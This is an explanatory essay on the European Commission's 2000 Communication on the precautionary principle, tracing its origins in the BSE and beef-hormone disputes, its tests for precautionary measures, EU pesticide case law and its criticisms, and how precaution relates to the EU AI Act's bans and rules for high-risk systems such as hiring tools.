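# The EU's 2000 Communication on the Precautionary Principle and AI Regulation

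## Why the Commission wrote the Communication and when it permits precaution

The precautionary principle allows public authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established the risk. It developed mainly in environmental policy, and versions of it appear in treaties on the seas, the climate and biological diversity. The European Union's central official account of it is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (the Communication). The Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted it on 2 February 2000 to explain when EU authorities may invoke the principle and what conditions their measures must meet. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came 24 years later and raises a new form of the same problem of how to regulate before the evidence is in.

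### Two disputes over beef

The first dispute began with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a brain disease of cattle first detected in the United Kingdom in 1986. BSE probably came from feed containing the remains of infected sheep, and it incubates for years, during which no test could find it in a living animal. On 20 March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a human brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but thought it the most likely explanation. Two days later the EU's own veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passes to humans, and recommended tighter controls on carcasses and feed. The Commission went further and on 27 March banned all exports of British cattle, beef and derived products, both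 to other EU countries and to the rest of the world.

The United Kingdom asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the ban. Its lawyers argued that existing controls had already made any risk negligible, and that the Commission had misused its powers. In *United Kingdom v Commission*, decided on 5 May 1998, the judges found nothing to show that the Commission's main purpose was economic. They held that where a risk to health is uncertain, the institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". The Commission had presented the ban as a temporary emergency measure and had promised inspections, further study and a review, which helped its case. The lenient test also helped, since the judges asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". The court followed the same reasoning in a parallel case referred by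 the English High Court.

In the most important passage, the judges relied on the Treaty's provisions on health and preventive action and did not name the precautionary principle. The European Commission later listed the passage in an annex to the Communication as case law supporting precaution.

The second dispute went badly for the EU. Since the 1980s it had restricted and then banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The case centred on the WTO's SPS Agreement, which governs national rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Article 5.1 requires countries to base such rules on a risk assessment, the scientific work of identifying a hazard and estimating how likely and severe the harm is. As an exception, Article 5.7 allows a country to act provisionally on the information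 it has when the evidence is insufficient, provided that it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The EU chose not to invoke that exception. It argued instead that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law, and that WTO judges should use it to interpret the ordinary duty to assess risk. In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had that status. It accepted that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, but held that the principle does not override the duty to assess risk.

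The EU then failed on the evidence. Most of the studies it submitted had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. One scientist, Dr Lucier, estimated that in every million women about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The WTO Appellate Body answered that Lucier had not studied hormone residues in meat, and that his opinion alone could not outweigh the studies that had. The EU had also raised the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones. It was entitled to assess that risk but had not done so. The United States and Canada retaliated from 26 July 1999 by suspending trade concessions worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million respectively, according to the European Commission's case summary, *WT/DS48*. The EU kept the ban anyway, and it was still in force when the Congressional Research Service's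 *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) appeared.

The EU won on one point when the WTO's Appellate Body reversed a lower panel's finding that the ban resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body noted the depth of public anxiety about cancer and black-market drugs, and the EU's argument that its own farmers had to obey the same prohibition. The suspicion of protectionism still shaped the Communication. One of its four aims was to prevent "unwarranted recourse" to the principle as "a disguised form of protectionism", and the European Commission insisted that its approach complied with WTO obligations.

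By then the member states had also asked for a text. On 13 April 1999 their ministers, meeting in the Council, urged the Commission to be "even more determined to be guided by the precautionary principle" and to develop "clear and effective guidelines" for applying it. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, describes this as a meeting of consumer ministers, who unanimously adopted a resolution on the Commission's consumer policy plans. Environment Commissioner Margot Wallström referred to BSE and a more recent dioxin scare when she presented the finished Communication to the European Parliament, according to *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

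The Commission was addressing both European consumers, who feared that authorities would act too late, and trading partners, who feared that authorities would act without evidence. In its press release *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), the Commission promised a basis for action when science gives no clear answer and ruled out decisions based on "irrational fears or perceptions".

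### What legal standing the text has

The Commission issued the Communication as "general guidance", not as law. It said that the document changes neither the Treaty nor EU legislation and does not claim to be the final word.

In 2000, the Treaty explicitly mentioned the principle only in Article 174, on environmental policy, and did not define it. The equivalent provision today is Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to the EU's own summary on EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*. The European Commission nevertheless argued that the principle also covers human, animal and plant health, citing other articles that require a high level of health and consumer protection, the BSE judgments, and its own earlier policy papers on food. It answered the lack of a definition by comparing precaution with other general notions in EU law, such as proportionality,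 whose meaning decision-makers and ultimately the courts have to work out.

The Communication set out the Commission's own reading of the law, but the member states soon backed it. In a resolution of December 2000, which Agence Europe printed in full, the Council endorsed the "broad lines" of the Communication and declared that the precautionary principle applied to health. The ministers also suggested considering whether to write the principle formally into the Treaty's provisions on health and consumers, which implies that those provisions did not yet include it.

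The Commission made a bolder and less well-supported claim when it described precaution as a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". Two years earlier, the WTO Appellate Body had found it "less than clear" that WTO members generally accepted the principle as such, and the United States had told the Appellate Body that precaution was more an "approach" than a principle.

### From a suspected harm to a decision

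The European Commission treats precaution as part of risk analysis, which it divides into risk assessment, risk management (the political step of deciding what to do about a risk) and risk communication. The procedure starts when someone identifies a possible harm from a phenomenon, product or process. Scientists then evaluate it as fully as they can, attempting four steps:

- Hazard identification: which biological, chemical or physical agent may cause harm?
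- Hazard characterisation: how severe is the harm, and how does it vary with the dose?
- Appraisal of exposure: how likely are people or the environment to come into contact with the agent?
- Risk characterisation: given the first three steps and their uncertainties, how probable, frequent and severe is the harm?

The BSE case shows how such an assessment can lack the data it needs. Scientists suspected that an infectious agent in cattle was a hazard, but they could not relate dose to effect because they had not established that the agent infected people at all. Exposure depended on whether slaughterhouses removed the dangerous tissue, and unannounced inspections from May 1995 had caught a significant proportion of them breaking the rules. Even the reassuring evidence on muscle meat was thin, and one member of the EU's veterinary committee pointed out that it came from only nine cattle. With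 so much missing, an overall estimate of the risk would have been close to a guess.

In such cases, the Commission wants the scientists' report to cover, where possible, the existing knowledge, how reliable they think the assessment is, what remains uncertain and, if necessary, what research could help. Uncertainty can come from the choice of variable, the measurements, the samples, the models or the assumed causal link, as well as from disagreement over existing data.

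The European Commission distinguishes the precautionary principle from the caution scientists already use when they assess risk. Toxicologists use animal studies to predict effects in people. When they set an acceptable daily intake, they apply a safety factor, which they make larger when the data are poor. They set no acceptable intake for substances known to cause cancer or genetic damage. The Commission calls this the "prudential approach" and regards it as part of the scientific opinion. For the Commission, precaution begins where these techniques stop working, because there is no model to extrapolate from or because scientists suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it. Society must then decide how much risk it will accept, which the Commission calls an "eminently political" decision. The distinction also has a practical purpose. A minister who did not know that toxicologists had already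 applied a safety factor might add a second margin, so the Commission asks risk managers to be "fully aware" of these factors.

The line between risk assessment and risk management is less clear than the Commission suggests. The Commission itself says that the prudential approach follows a policy fixed before any assessment takes place, so the assessment already includes a choice about how cautious to be. The distinction had also helped the EU's opponents more than the EU in the hormones case, where the WTO panel used it to exclude the danger of misuse from risk assessment. The Appellate Body corrected the panel, observing that the SPS Agreement nowhere mentions risk management. The Council still kept the separation. In the resolution printed by Agence Europe, ministers asked that those who assess risks be functionally separate from those who manage them, with a continuing exchange between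 the two.

The trigger has two parts. Someone must have identified potentially negative effects, and the data must be too sparse, inconclusive or imprecise for a scientific evaluation to determine the risk "with sufficient certainty". The European Commission ties both parts to the level of protection that a political authority has chosen for its society, so there must be reasonable grounds for concern that the effects would be inconsistent with that level. The Commission puts no figure on "sufficient certainty", and it is hard to see how it could, because a society that has chosen very high protection will consider smaller doubts worth acting on.

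Uncertainty alone does not meet the test, since one can always imagine that a product does some unknown harm. The Commission says that the principle can never justify arbitrary decisions, and EU judges later defined the minimum evidence more precisely. According to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case law of the EU's Court of First Instance, the court did not demand conclusive evidence of a risk but refused to accept a measure based on "mere conjecture". In the Commission's view, once the evidence passes that minimum, the lack of a demonstrated cause, a measured dose-response relationship or a calculated probability should not justify inaction.

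The scientific community does not have to agree either. Authorities should take due account of a view that only a minority of scientists hold, provided that the minority's "credibility and reputation" are recognised. The European Commission cited the hormones ruling, in which the Appellate Body had said that disagreement among qualified scientists may itself indicate uncertainty. Under the same ruling, governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from respected sources, but Lucier's estimate failed because no specific research supported it. The Commission did not say who decides whether a minority is credible, and in a real controversy that credibility may itself be disputed. The Council responded by requiring risk assessments to report minority opinions, so that decision-makers at least see them.

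Once the trigger is met, politicians must respond, though not necessarily by regulating. They should consider what might happen if they do nothing, involve the interested parties as early as possible, and decide openly whether to wait for more data. The European Commission wrote that doing nothing "may be a response in its own right". Funding research, warning the public or issuing a recommendation may also be a response. The authorities choose a measure only after they have decided to act, and the measure must then pass further tests, including proportionality.

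### Between Rio and Wingspread

Two other versions of the principle were in circulation when the Commission wrote the Communication. Governments adopted the milder one at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. It applies to states according to their capabilities and places no requirements on the person who proposes a risky activity.

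The stronger version came from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the organisers, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement omits several of Rio's qualifications. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious or irreversible, and says precautionary measures "should be taken" without mentioning cost-effectiveness. The participants also distrusted risk assessment, on which the Commission relies, because they believed regulation based on it had failed to protect people and nature adequately. They placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

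Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a company that wants to discharge a new chemical into a river can say nothing and wait for the government to act. Under the Wingspread Statement, it must vouch that the chemical is harmless and answer for the damage if it is wrong. The European Commission takes a position between the two. It goes beyond Rio by covering health as well as the environment and by allowing authorities to make a producer supply the evidence. But it wants a scientific evaluation first and leaves the decision to act to politicians. Outside the sectors where products already need approval before sale, it would shift the burden of proof to the company only case by case.

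## The tests a precautionary measure must pass

Once politicians have decided to act on an uncertain risk, the European Commission expects their measure to pass five tests. The measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. Authorities must also compare the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, and review the measure as science develops. Authorities need less evidence to act when a risk is uncertain, but the Commission applies the same tests as it does to measures based on complete evidence, and it wrote that precaution is "no excuse" for departing from them.

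### Proportionality and zero risk

A proportionate measure achieves the level of protection a society has chosen and goes no further. Suppose a government suspects that a contaminant in a food causes illness, and heating the food would reduce the risk to the chosen level. A ban on the food would fail the test, because requiring heating would protect people equally well. The European Commission's list of milder options includes treatment, reduced exposure, tighter controls, provisional limits, advice to people at risk, and safer substitutes.

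A precautionary measure must not aim at zero risk, which the Commission says "rarely exists". EU judges have since concluded that authorities may not demand proof that a product carries no risk before they relax or withdraw a measure, because scientists can generally never provide such proof.

A total ban may still be lawful. The Commission wrote that a ban is disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others, depending on whether a milder measure would achieve the chosen level of protection. Authorities that do not know how people come into contact with a hazard cannot tell whether tighter controls would work, which can rule out the milder options. A delay between exposure and harm also favours strict measures. If an illness appears twenty years after exposure, authorities can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure, before anyone is ill.

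The weakness of the proportionality test is that the politicians who choose a measure also choose the level of protection it is judged against. A government that sets a very high level can therefore justify a very strict measure. EU judges ordinarily also ask whether a measure's disadvantages are out of proportion to its aims. The Commission left most of that question to its test of costs and benefits.

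### Equal treatment and consistency

Under the non-discrimination test, authorities must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise. A country would fail the test if it banned imports containing a suspect additive but let its own producers keep using it. The European Commission warned against arbitrary distinctions based on a product's geographical origin or production process, an obvious concern after the hormones dispute.

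Deciding which situations are comparable is often hard. In 2013, the Commission restricted certain insecticides to protect bees. A company representing German rapeseed breeders complained that the restrictions covered winter rapeseed but not winter cereals, although farmers sow both at a time of year when bees are less active. EU judges accepted the distinction because rapeseed attracts bees when it flowers and winter cereals do not.

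Under the consistency test, a precautionary measure should be similar in nature and scope to measures already taken in equivalent areas where all the scientific data are available. A government that only requires a warning label for a well-understood skin irritant would need a reason to ban a substance it merely suspects of causing similar irritation. The comparison is awkward because nobody yet knows how harmful the suspect substance is. EU judges later described the Commission's wording as "very general, even vague" and thought the test largely overlapped with non-discrimination.

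### Costs, benefits and the priority of health

The fourth test requires authorities to compare the likely consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, in both the short and long term. The European Commission wanted authorities to carry out an economic cost-benefit analysis "where this is appropriate and possible", and also to consider how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. The measure must bring an overall advantage in reducing risk to an acceptable level.

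The Commission also stated that public health should "undoubtedly" carry more weight than economic considerations, but did not say how much more. It took this rule from a court order of June 1999. EU judges give similar priority to the environment, and have held that this priority can justify substantial losses for some traders. The rule settles conflicts between health and money, but it does not help when both options endanger health, for example when banning one pesticide leads farmers to use another.

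Another difficulty is that the Commission asked authorities to compare the "most likely" consequences. Harms that call for precaution may be unlikely but very severe, or so poorly understood that nobody can say how likely they are. An authority that considered only the most likely outcomes could overlook the danger that had prompted it to act. The test also prescribes no method or weights for the comparison, so an authority fails it most clearly by not making one.

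### Provisional measures without an end date

Precautionary measures are provisional, but they need not expire on a fixed date. The European Commission would keep them as long as the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept. Scientific research must continue in the meantime, and new findings may require authorities to change or abolish a measure.

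The Commission borrowed much of this from Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, the WTO's exception for provisional measures. In a dispute over Japanese import rules, the WTO's Appellate Body had held that how long a country may take to review a measure depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain. The Commission added that authorities should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delay.

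A government would fail this test if it imposed a ban and then made no attempt to resolve the uncertainty. The test is less useful when research continues for decades without an answer, because a provisional ban can then become permanent in practice. A fixed expiry date would prevent that, but it would also end protection regardless of the evidence.

### Who must produce the evidence

According to the European Commission, who must do the research depends on whether a product needs approval before it is sold. EU law requires this approval for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Lawmakers treat these substances as hazardous until proven otherwise, so the company must show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Authorities may not approve a substance, except for testing, until someone can evaluate the risk to human health with sufficient certainty.

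Most other products can go on sale without such approval. If someone suspects harm, a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission allowed authorities to shift this burden to the producer, manufacturer or importer as part of a precautionary measure, but only case by case. Its stated aim was to let companies with an economic interest in the product fund the missing research voluntarily.

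Even under prior approval, the burden of proof can move back to the authorities. When a pesticide maker first applies, it must show that its product meets the conditions for approval, but if the Commission reopens an approval before it expires, the Commission must show that the product no longer meets them. EU judges have made this fairly easy, because they require solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt about the product but do not require the Commission to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

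### The pesticide judgments of 2018

Two judgments of 17 May 2018 show how EU judges apply these rules. Both came from the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, and concerned insecticides that might harm bees.

The larger case involved the neonicotinoid insecticides clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid. In March 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary levels of these chemicals could threaten honeybee and bumblebee colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and pesticides, to reassess the risk. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks from insecticide dust during sowing, residues in nectar and pollen, and the droplets that some plants exude. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission*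 (2021), EFSA also listed many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of colonies. In May 2013 the Commission banned all amateur use of the three chemicals and most uses on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers.

The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta sued, and Syngenta also demanded at least €367.9 million in compensation. They argued, among other things, that the Commission had ignored its own Communication by failing to carry out an impact assessment. The judges answered that the Commission only had to acquaint itself with the likely effects, good and bad, and take them into account. It did not have to write a formal report, because the Communication does not prescribe any particular format. It also did not have to calculate costs precisely, because precaution applies when the consequences of acting and not acting are not fully known.

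The Commission met that standard with an internal note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible Commissioner. An annex to the note summarised the main results of an economic study commissioned by Bayer and Syngenta, including its forecasts for jobs and the economy. The judges also noted that Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had earlier suspended some uses of the chemicals without reporting harm to farming or the environment. The Commission could rely on the absence of such reports and did not have to investigate further.

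The judges were similarly lenient on proportionality. As in the BSE case, they asked only whether the restrictions were "manifestly inappropriate". The Commission had banned spraying the chemicals on the leaves of many crops, although EFSA had not yet assessed that use. The judges found insufficient evidence for the Commission's theory that the chemicals travel from the leaves into pollen, which rested on a single study of a different neonicotinoid. They still upheld the ban, because spray also falls on the soil, where roots can absorb it. They even upheld the ban on indoor use by amateurs, accepting something close to the pursuit of zero risk. In one survey, 34% of people said they read pesticide labels only sometimes or never, and the judges reasoned that a complete ban was more certain to work than trusting users.

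The Commission lost the second case, which the chemical company BASF had brought over the insecticide fipronil. The General Court of the European Union's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU level* (2018) explains that the Commission had restricted fipronil without first comparing the consequences of acting with those of not acting. The judges found that this breached the precautionary principle and annulled most of the restrictions. A ban on selling treated seeds remained in force because BASF did not sell such seeds and so had no right to challenge it.

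Comparing costs and benefits is therefore a legal duty, though an undemanding one. In the Bayer case, an annex to a briefing note helped to satisfy it. The rulings are less clear on whether the Communication binds the Commission. In Bayer, the judges measured the Commission's conduct against the "requirements" of the Communication, which suggests that the Commission must follow its own published guidance, but they found no breach, so they did not have to decide what would follow from one. In the fipronil case, the General Court described the failure as a breach of the precautionary principle, which EU judges treat as a general principle of EU law. A company can rely on that principle whatever the status of the Communication.

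Bayer appealed without Syngenta and lost. In its press release *European Court of Justice confirms 2013 restrictions on neonics* (2021), PAN Europe, an environmental group that had intervened in the case, welcomed the ruling as support for restricting pesticides under uncertainty.

### Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known philosophical objection to the principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Suppose the principle tells governments to prevent any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. Regulation might cause serious harm too, because it can keep a useful medicine off the market, push people towards a more dangerous substitute, or make them poorer and therefore less healthy. The principle then forbids the activity, regulating it, and every option in between. Sunstein thinks people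 find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks, often new or vivid ones, and overlook others.

Sunstein's argument that the precautionary principle contradicts itself works against a rule such as the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, regardless of what those measures might do. It does not work in the same way against the Communication, because the European Commission never required authorities to act on every suspected harm and told them to compare the dangers of acting with those of doing nothing. Sunstein accepts that weaker versions of the principle, which hold only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, avoid the contradiction.

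His point about neglected risks is harder to dismiss. Bayer and Syngenta argued that farmers who lost neonicotinoids would turn to older insecticides, applied in higher doses and often sprayed on leaves, which might harm bees even more. The judges agreed that some farmers would probably switch, but rejected the argument because the companies' study had not examined how the substitutes would affect bees. The Commission had acted on reasonable doubts about the neonicotinoids, whereas the companies needed evidence that the replacements were dangerous. The Communication tells authorities to weigh both risks, but EU judges do not require them to investigate both equally well.

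### Vague tests and arbitrary decisions

Other critics accept that the principle is coherent but think it too vague to constrain anyone. In *Arbitrary and Capricious* (2004), a study of how the EU courts used the principle, Gary Marchant and Kenneth Mossman argued that without a clear definition, similar risks could be treated very differently. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *What Price Safety?* (2002) that the principle leads governments to spend heavily on minor risks. His example was the EU's limits on aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces in nuts and cereals. World Bank economists had estimated that the limits would cost African exporters about $670 million while preventing fewer than two deaths a year per billion people.

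Aflatoxins are an imperfect example because scientists already knew that they cause cancer, and the European Commission classes strict limits on known toxic contaminants as ordinary caution within risk assessment, not as precaution. The broader complaint still applies to the Communication, because the Commission put no figure on the uncertainty that justifies action, the extra weight that health deserves or the maximum length of a provisional measure. EU judges found the consistency test vague, and they reject the Commission's view of complex facts only when a company's evidence makes it implausible.

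Defenders reply that the principle also restrains the authorities. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, presents it as an "inner limit" on the broad discretion of EU institutions. The case law gives this view some support. Judges require a scientific assessment by independent experts, reject mere conjecture and, as BASF showed, annul measures when the Commission has not considered the consequences. These checks mostly concern how the Commission reaches a decision, so they can stop a careless official more easily than a determined one who follows the procedure and then chooses an extreme measure. This is the most serious of the general criticisms of the Communication.

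### The innovation principle

In 2013 the European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank with corporate funding, began promoting an "innovation principle" to balance the precautionary principle. Lawmakers would have to consider the effect on innovation whenever they planned precautionary legislation. Ministers in the Council endorsed the idea in 2016. Supporters fear that officials see the harm a new product might do but overlook the benefits lost when a company abandons one.

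The Communication already includes much of what the innovation principle would require. Authorities must weigh the loss of a useful product against the harm of doing nothing. The innovation principle adds little if it only repeats this duty, and if it gives innovation the same weight as health, it conflicts with the priority that the Commission and EU judges give to health. Critics also point out that the EU treaties name the precautionary principle but contain no innovation principle. The proposal is stronger as a criticism of practice, since the judges in Bayer accepted such a brief review of the economic effects.

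### Environmental groups and the cost test

Environmental campaigners see the opposite danger. They argue that any comparison of costs and benefits favours the product, because a company can state today what a ban will cost it, while the benefits are uncertain, spread across many people and perhaps decades away. Companies often supply the figures too, as Bayer and Syngenta did. The fipronil ruling adds to the worry, since judges struck down protection for bees because the comparison was missing, not because the insecticide had proved safe.

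The European Commission had answered part of this objection in advance. It did not require authorities to put a price on every benefit, it told them to count long-term effects, and it gave health the greater weight. Under those rules, the restrictions in the Bayer case survived despite the industry's forecasts of economic loss. The objection therefore applies more to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which refers only to "cost-effective" measures and does not mention the priority of health. For the Communication, the remaining danger is mainly procedural. The Commission could have avoided its defeat over fipronil by making the comparison before it acted.

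Some activists distrust prior approval because the manufacturer that must prove its product safe also supplies the safety studies. French campaigners made this argument in their defence after damaging products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. The EU's highest court held that the approval system is compatible with the precautionary principle (Steptoe, *The Court of Justice of the EU rules that the pre-market approval regime is compatible with the precautionary principle*). Making producers pay for the studies saves public money, but the authorities then need enough expertise to check them.

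## Precaution in the AI Act's rules for AI systems

In June 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, a single law covering AI in most of the economy. It bans a short list of practices and imposes safeguards on high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Act adds no new duties for most other AI systems, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models.

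The Act's preamble justifies this arrangement as proportionate. Recital 26 calls for a "clearly defined risk-based approach" that fits the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks, and does not mention precaution. The explicit references to the precautionary principle are in documents related to the Act.

### Where EU documents connect precaution with AI

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the Commission had set up a year earlier, published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. A summary by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, highlights the group's advice that the EU should take a risk-based approach to new AI rules in general and a precautionary one to "specifically risky AI". As summarised, the advice makes precaution depend on how dangerous the AI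 is. In the Communication, precaution also depends on scientific uncertainty, and a grave but well-understood danger calls for ordinary regulation.

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the European Commission traced its preparatory work back to the expert group. It therefore had the group's advice when it drafted the law, but that does not prove it followed the recommendation on precaution.

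A clearer link appears in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain the Act's bans. The law professor Carla Gulotta regards point 93 as the Commission's first reference to the precautionary principle in relation to AI (Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*). If she is right, the Commission did not invoke the principle in the 2021 proposal or its impact assessment, and scholars who find precaution in the Act are interpreting its structure.

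The AI Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In interpreting this condition, the Commission read the Act's aim of a "high level of protection" together with Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the environmental provision that contains the precautionary principle. It concluded that authorities should count indirect and systemic harms as well as immediate ones.

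The guidelines use the principle in an unusual way, to widen the kinds of harm that count. In the Communication, precaution determines how much evidence authorities need before they act. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission reads "significant harm" narrowly and excludes minor injuries such as bruises. Gulotta objects that any physical or psychological harm should count, and she wants precaution to guide the development of AI as well as the interpretation of the law.

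The Treaty provides a less direct link. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. When the Commission proposes such rules on health, safety, the environment or consumer protection, it must start from a high level of protection and take account of new scientific facts. That list omits fundamental rights, although Article 1 of the AI Act calls for a high level of protection for them too. The Treaty duty permits precaution but does not require it, because a legislator can also protect people well against risks that are thoroughly understood.

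### Bans that no study could lift

Article 5 of the 2024 text prohibits eight practices. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

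Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, calls the bans in Article 5 "essentially a de facto application of the precautionary principle", because lawmakers acted before grave harm had occurred. Under the Communication, a total ban is proportionate only if no milder measure would achieve the chosen level of protection. The exceptions in Article 5 suggest that lawmakers considered narrower options. Police may use live facial recognition to find missing persons or respond to terrorist threats, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

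The AI Act's ban on social scoring does not fit the Communication's description of bans that respond to missing knowledge and last until researchers supply it. Lawmakers object to the practice itself, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour and withholds services from those with low ratings, and no study could show that it was safe. The ban on manipulation is closer to precaution because authorities can apply it when significant harm is likely but has not yet occurred.

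Some campaigners had asked for rules closer to the Communication's model. *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), a proposal from the non-profit legal centre ECNL, recommended that assessors who are uncertain about a risk rate it higher rather than lower. It also invoked the precautionary principle to support a ban or a moratorium on AI whose consequences are inherently incompatible with human rights. A moratorium would have been provisional, unlike the bans in Article 5.

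### Who must prove that a hiring tool is safe

Suppose a software company develops a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Without the AI Act, the company could sell it freely, and a rejected applicant or a public authority would usually have to challenge it afterwards. Article 6 of the Act refers to a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas of life and includes filtering job applications. The Act therefore presumes that the tool is high-risk before anyone has examined it.

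The company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, can try to rebut that presumption. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that finds duplicate applications might qualify. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, such as a tool that ranks people by their qualifications and work history. The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt and must document that judgement.

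*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that letting providers classify their own systems invites "risk hacking". A provider that can choose how to measure risk has an incentive to choose a method that puts its product in a lower category.

If the tool remains high-risk, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". For a hiring tool, that means testing whether the rankings disadvantage women or older applicants, correcting the training data or the model if they do, and warning employers about any problem that remains. The provider must also document the system and design it so that a person can oversee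 it.

Teichmann compares this duty with a safety engineering rule that requires operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must add safeguards until reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth. The comparison fits the Communication's rejection of zero risk. However, a factory can count accidents, whereas the Act gives no figure for how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable.

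Article 43 then requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets all these requirements. The provider of a hiring tool does this check itself. Independent bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI in medical devices and other products that already needed an independent check.

The reversed burden of proof is therefore weaker than it is for pesticides. A pesticide maker must persuade a public authority before it can sell its product. The provider of a hiring tool must collect evidence and draw up a formal declaration, but it assesses its own compliance and needs no outside approval before the sale. If it follows official European technical standards, the law presumes that it meets the requirements those standards cover. Gulotta criticises the Act for relying too heavily on self-assessment without credible public oversight. Her objection is stronger than the one French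 campaigners made about glyphosate, because an authority did review the manufacturer's studies in that case.

Once the hiring tool is on sale, some duties pass to the employer, which must assign someone to oversee the tool and must tell applicants that it is in use. A public hospital must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This requirement does not apply to a private retailer that uses the same software to recruit shop assistants, although its applicants face the same risk of discrimination.

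If an authority later suspects a problem, it can demand the provider's records and evaluate the system. It can order corrections even if the system complies with the Act, but it must first find that the system presents a risk. The burden of proof has by then largely returned to the authority, much as it does when the Commission reopens a pesticide approval.

### Costs, benefits and thin evidence

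In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers supports regulating AI according to risk but argues that the EU has not really done so. He acknowledges support for the paper from the technology industry association CCIA Europe. Several of his objections correspond to the Communication's tests.

Ebers mainly criticizes the Act for considering the dangers of AI without weighing its benefits. He contrasts it with the EU's law on medical devices, under which a manufacturer may justify a risk by showing that the benefits to patients outweigh it. If an opaque neural network detects a disease more accurately than a simpler program whose reasoning doctors can follow, the manufacturer can argue under that law that the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of transparency. Ebers considers it unclear whether that argument counts under the AI Act.

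Article 7, which governs changes to the list of high-risk uses, does mention benefits. The Commission may add a use within the eight areas if its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. It must consider, among other criteria, whether the use has already caused harm or serious concern, whether people can reverse the outcome, and how large and likely the benefits are. Ebers argues that benefits should be considered separately, not as one of the factors for measuring risk.

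The Communication's test of costs and benefits supports Ebers on the principle, but it does not require a separate calculation for every entry in the list. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment compared several policy options for the whole law, and EU judges accepted a much briefer review in the Bayer case. The final list is harder to defend because, according to Ebers, the European Parliament and the Council added uses and prohibitions during the negotiations with little or no justification. Teichmann writes that the benefits of high-risk systems "are considered to outweigh the risks" if providers apply proper controls, but Ebers finds no record of how lawmakers reached that view for each use.

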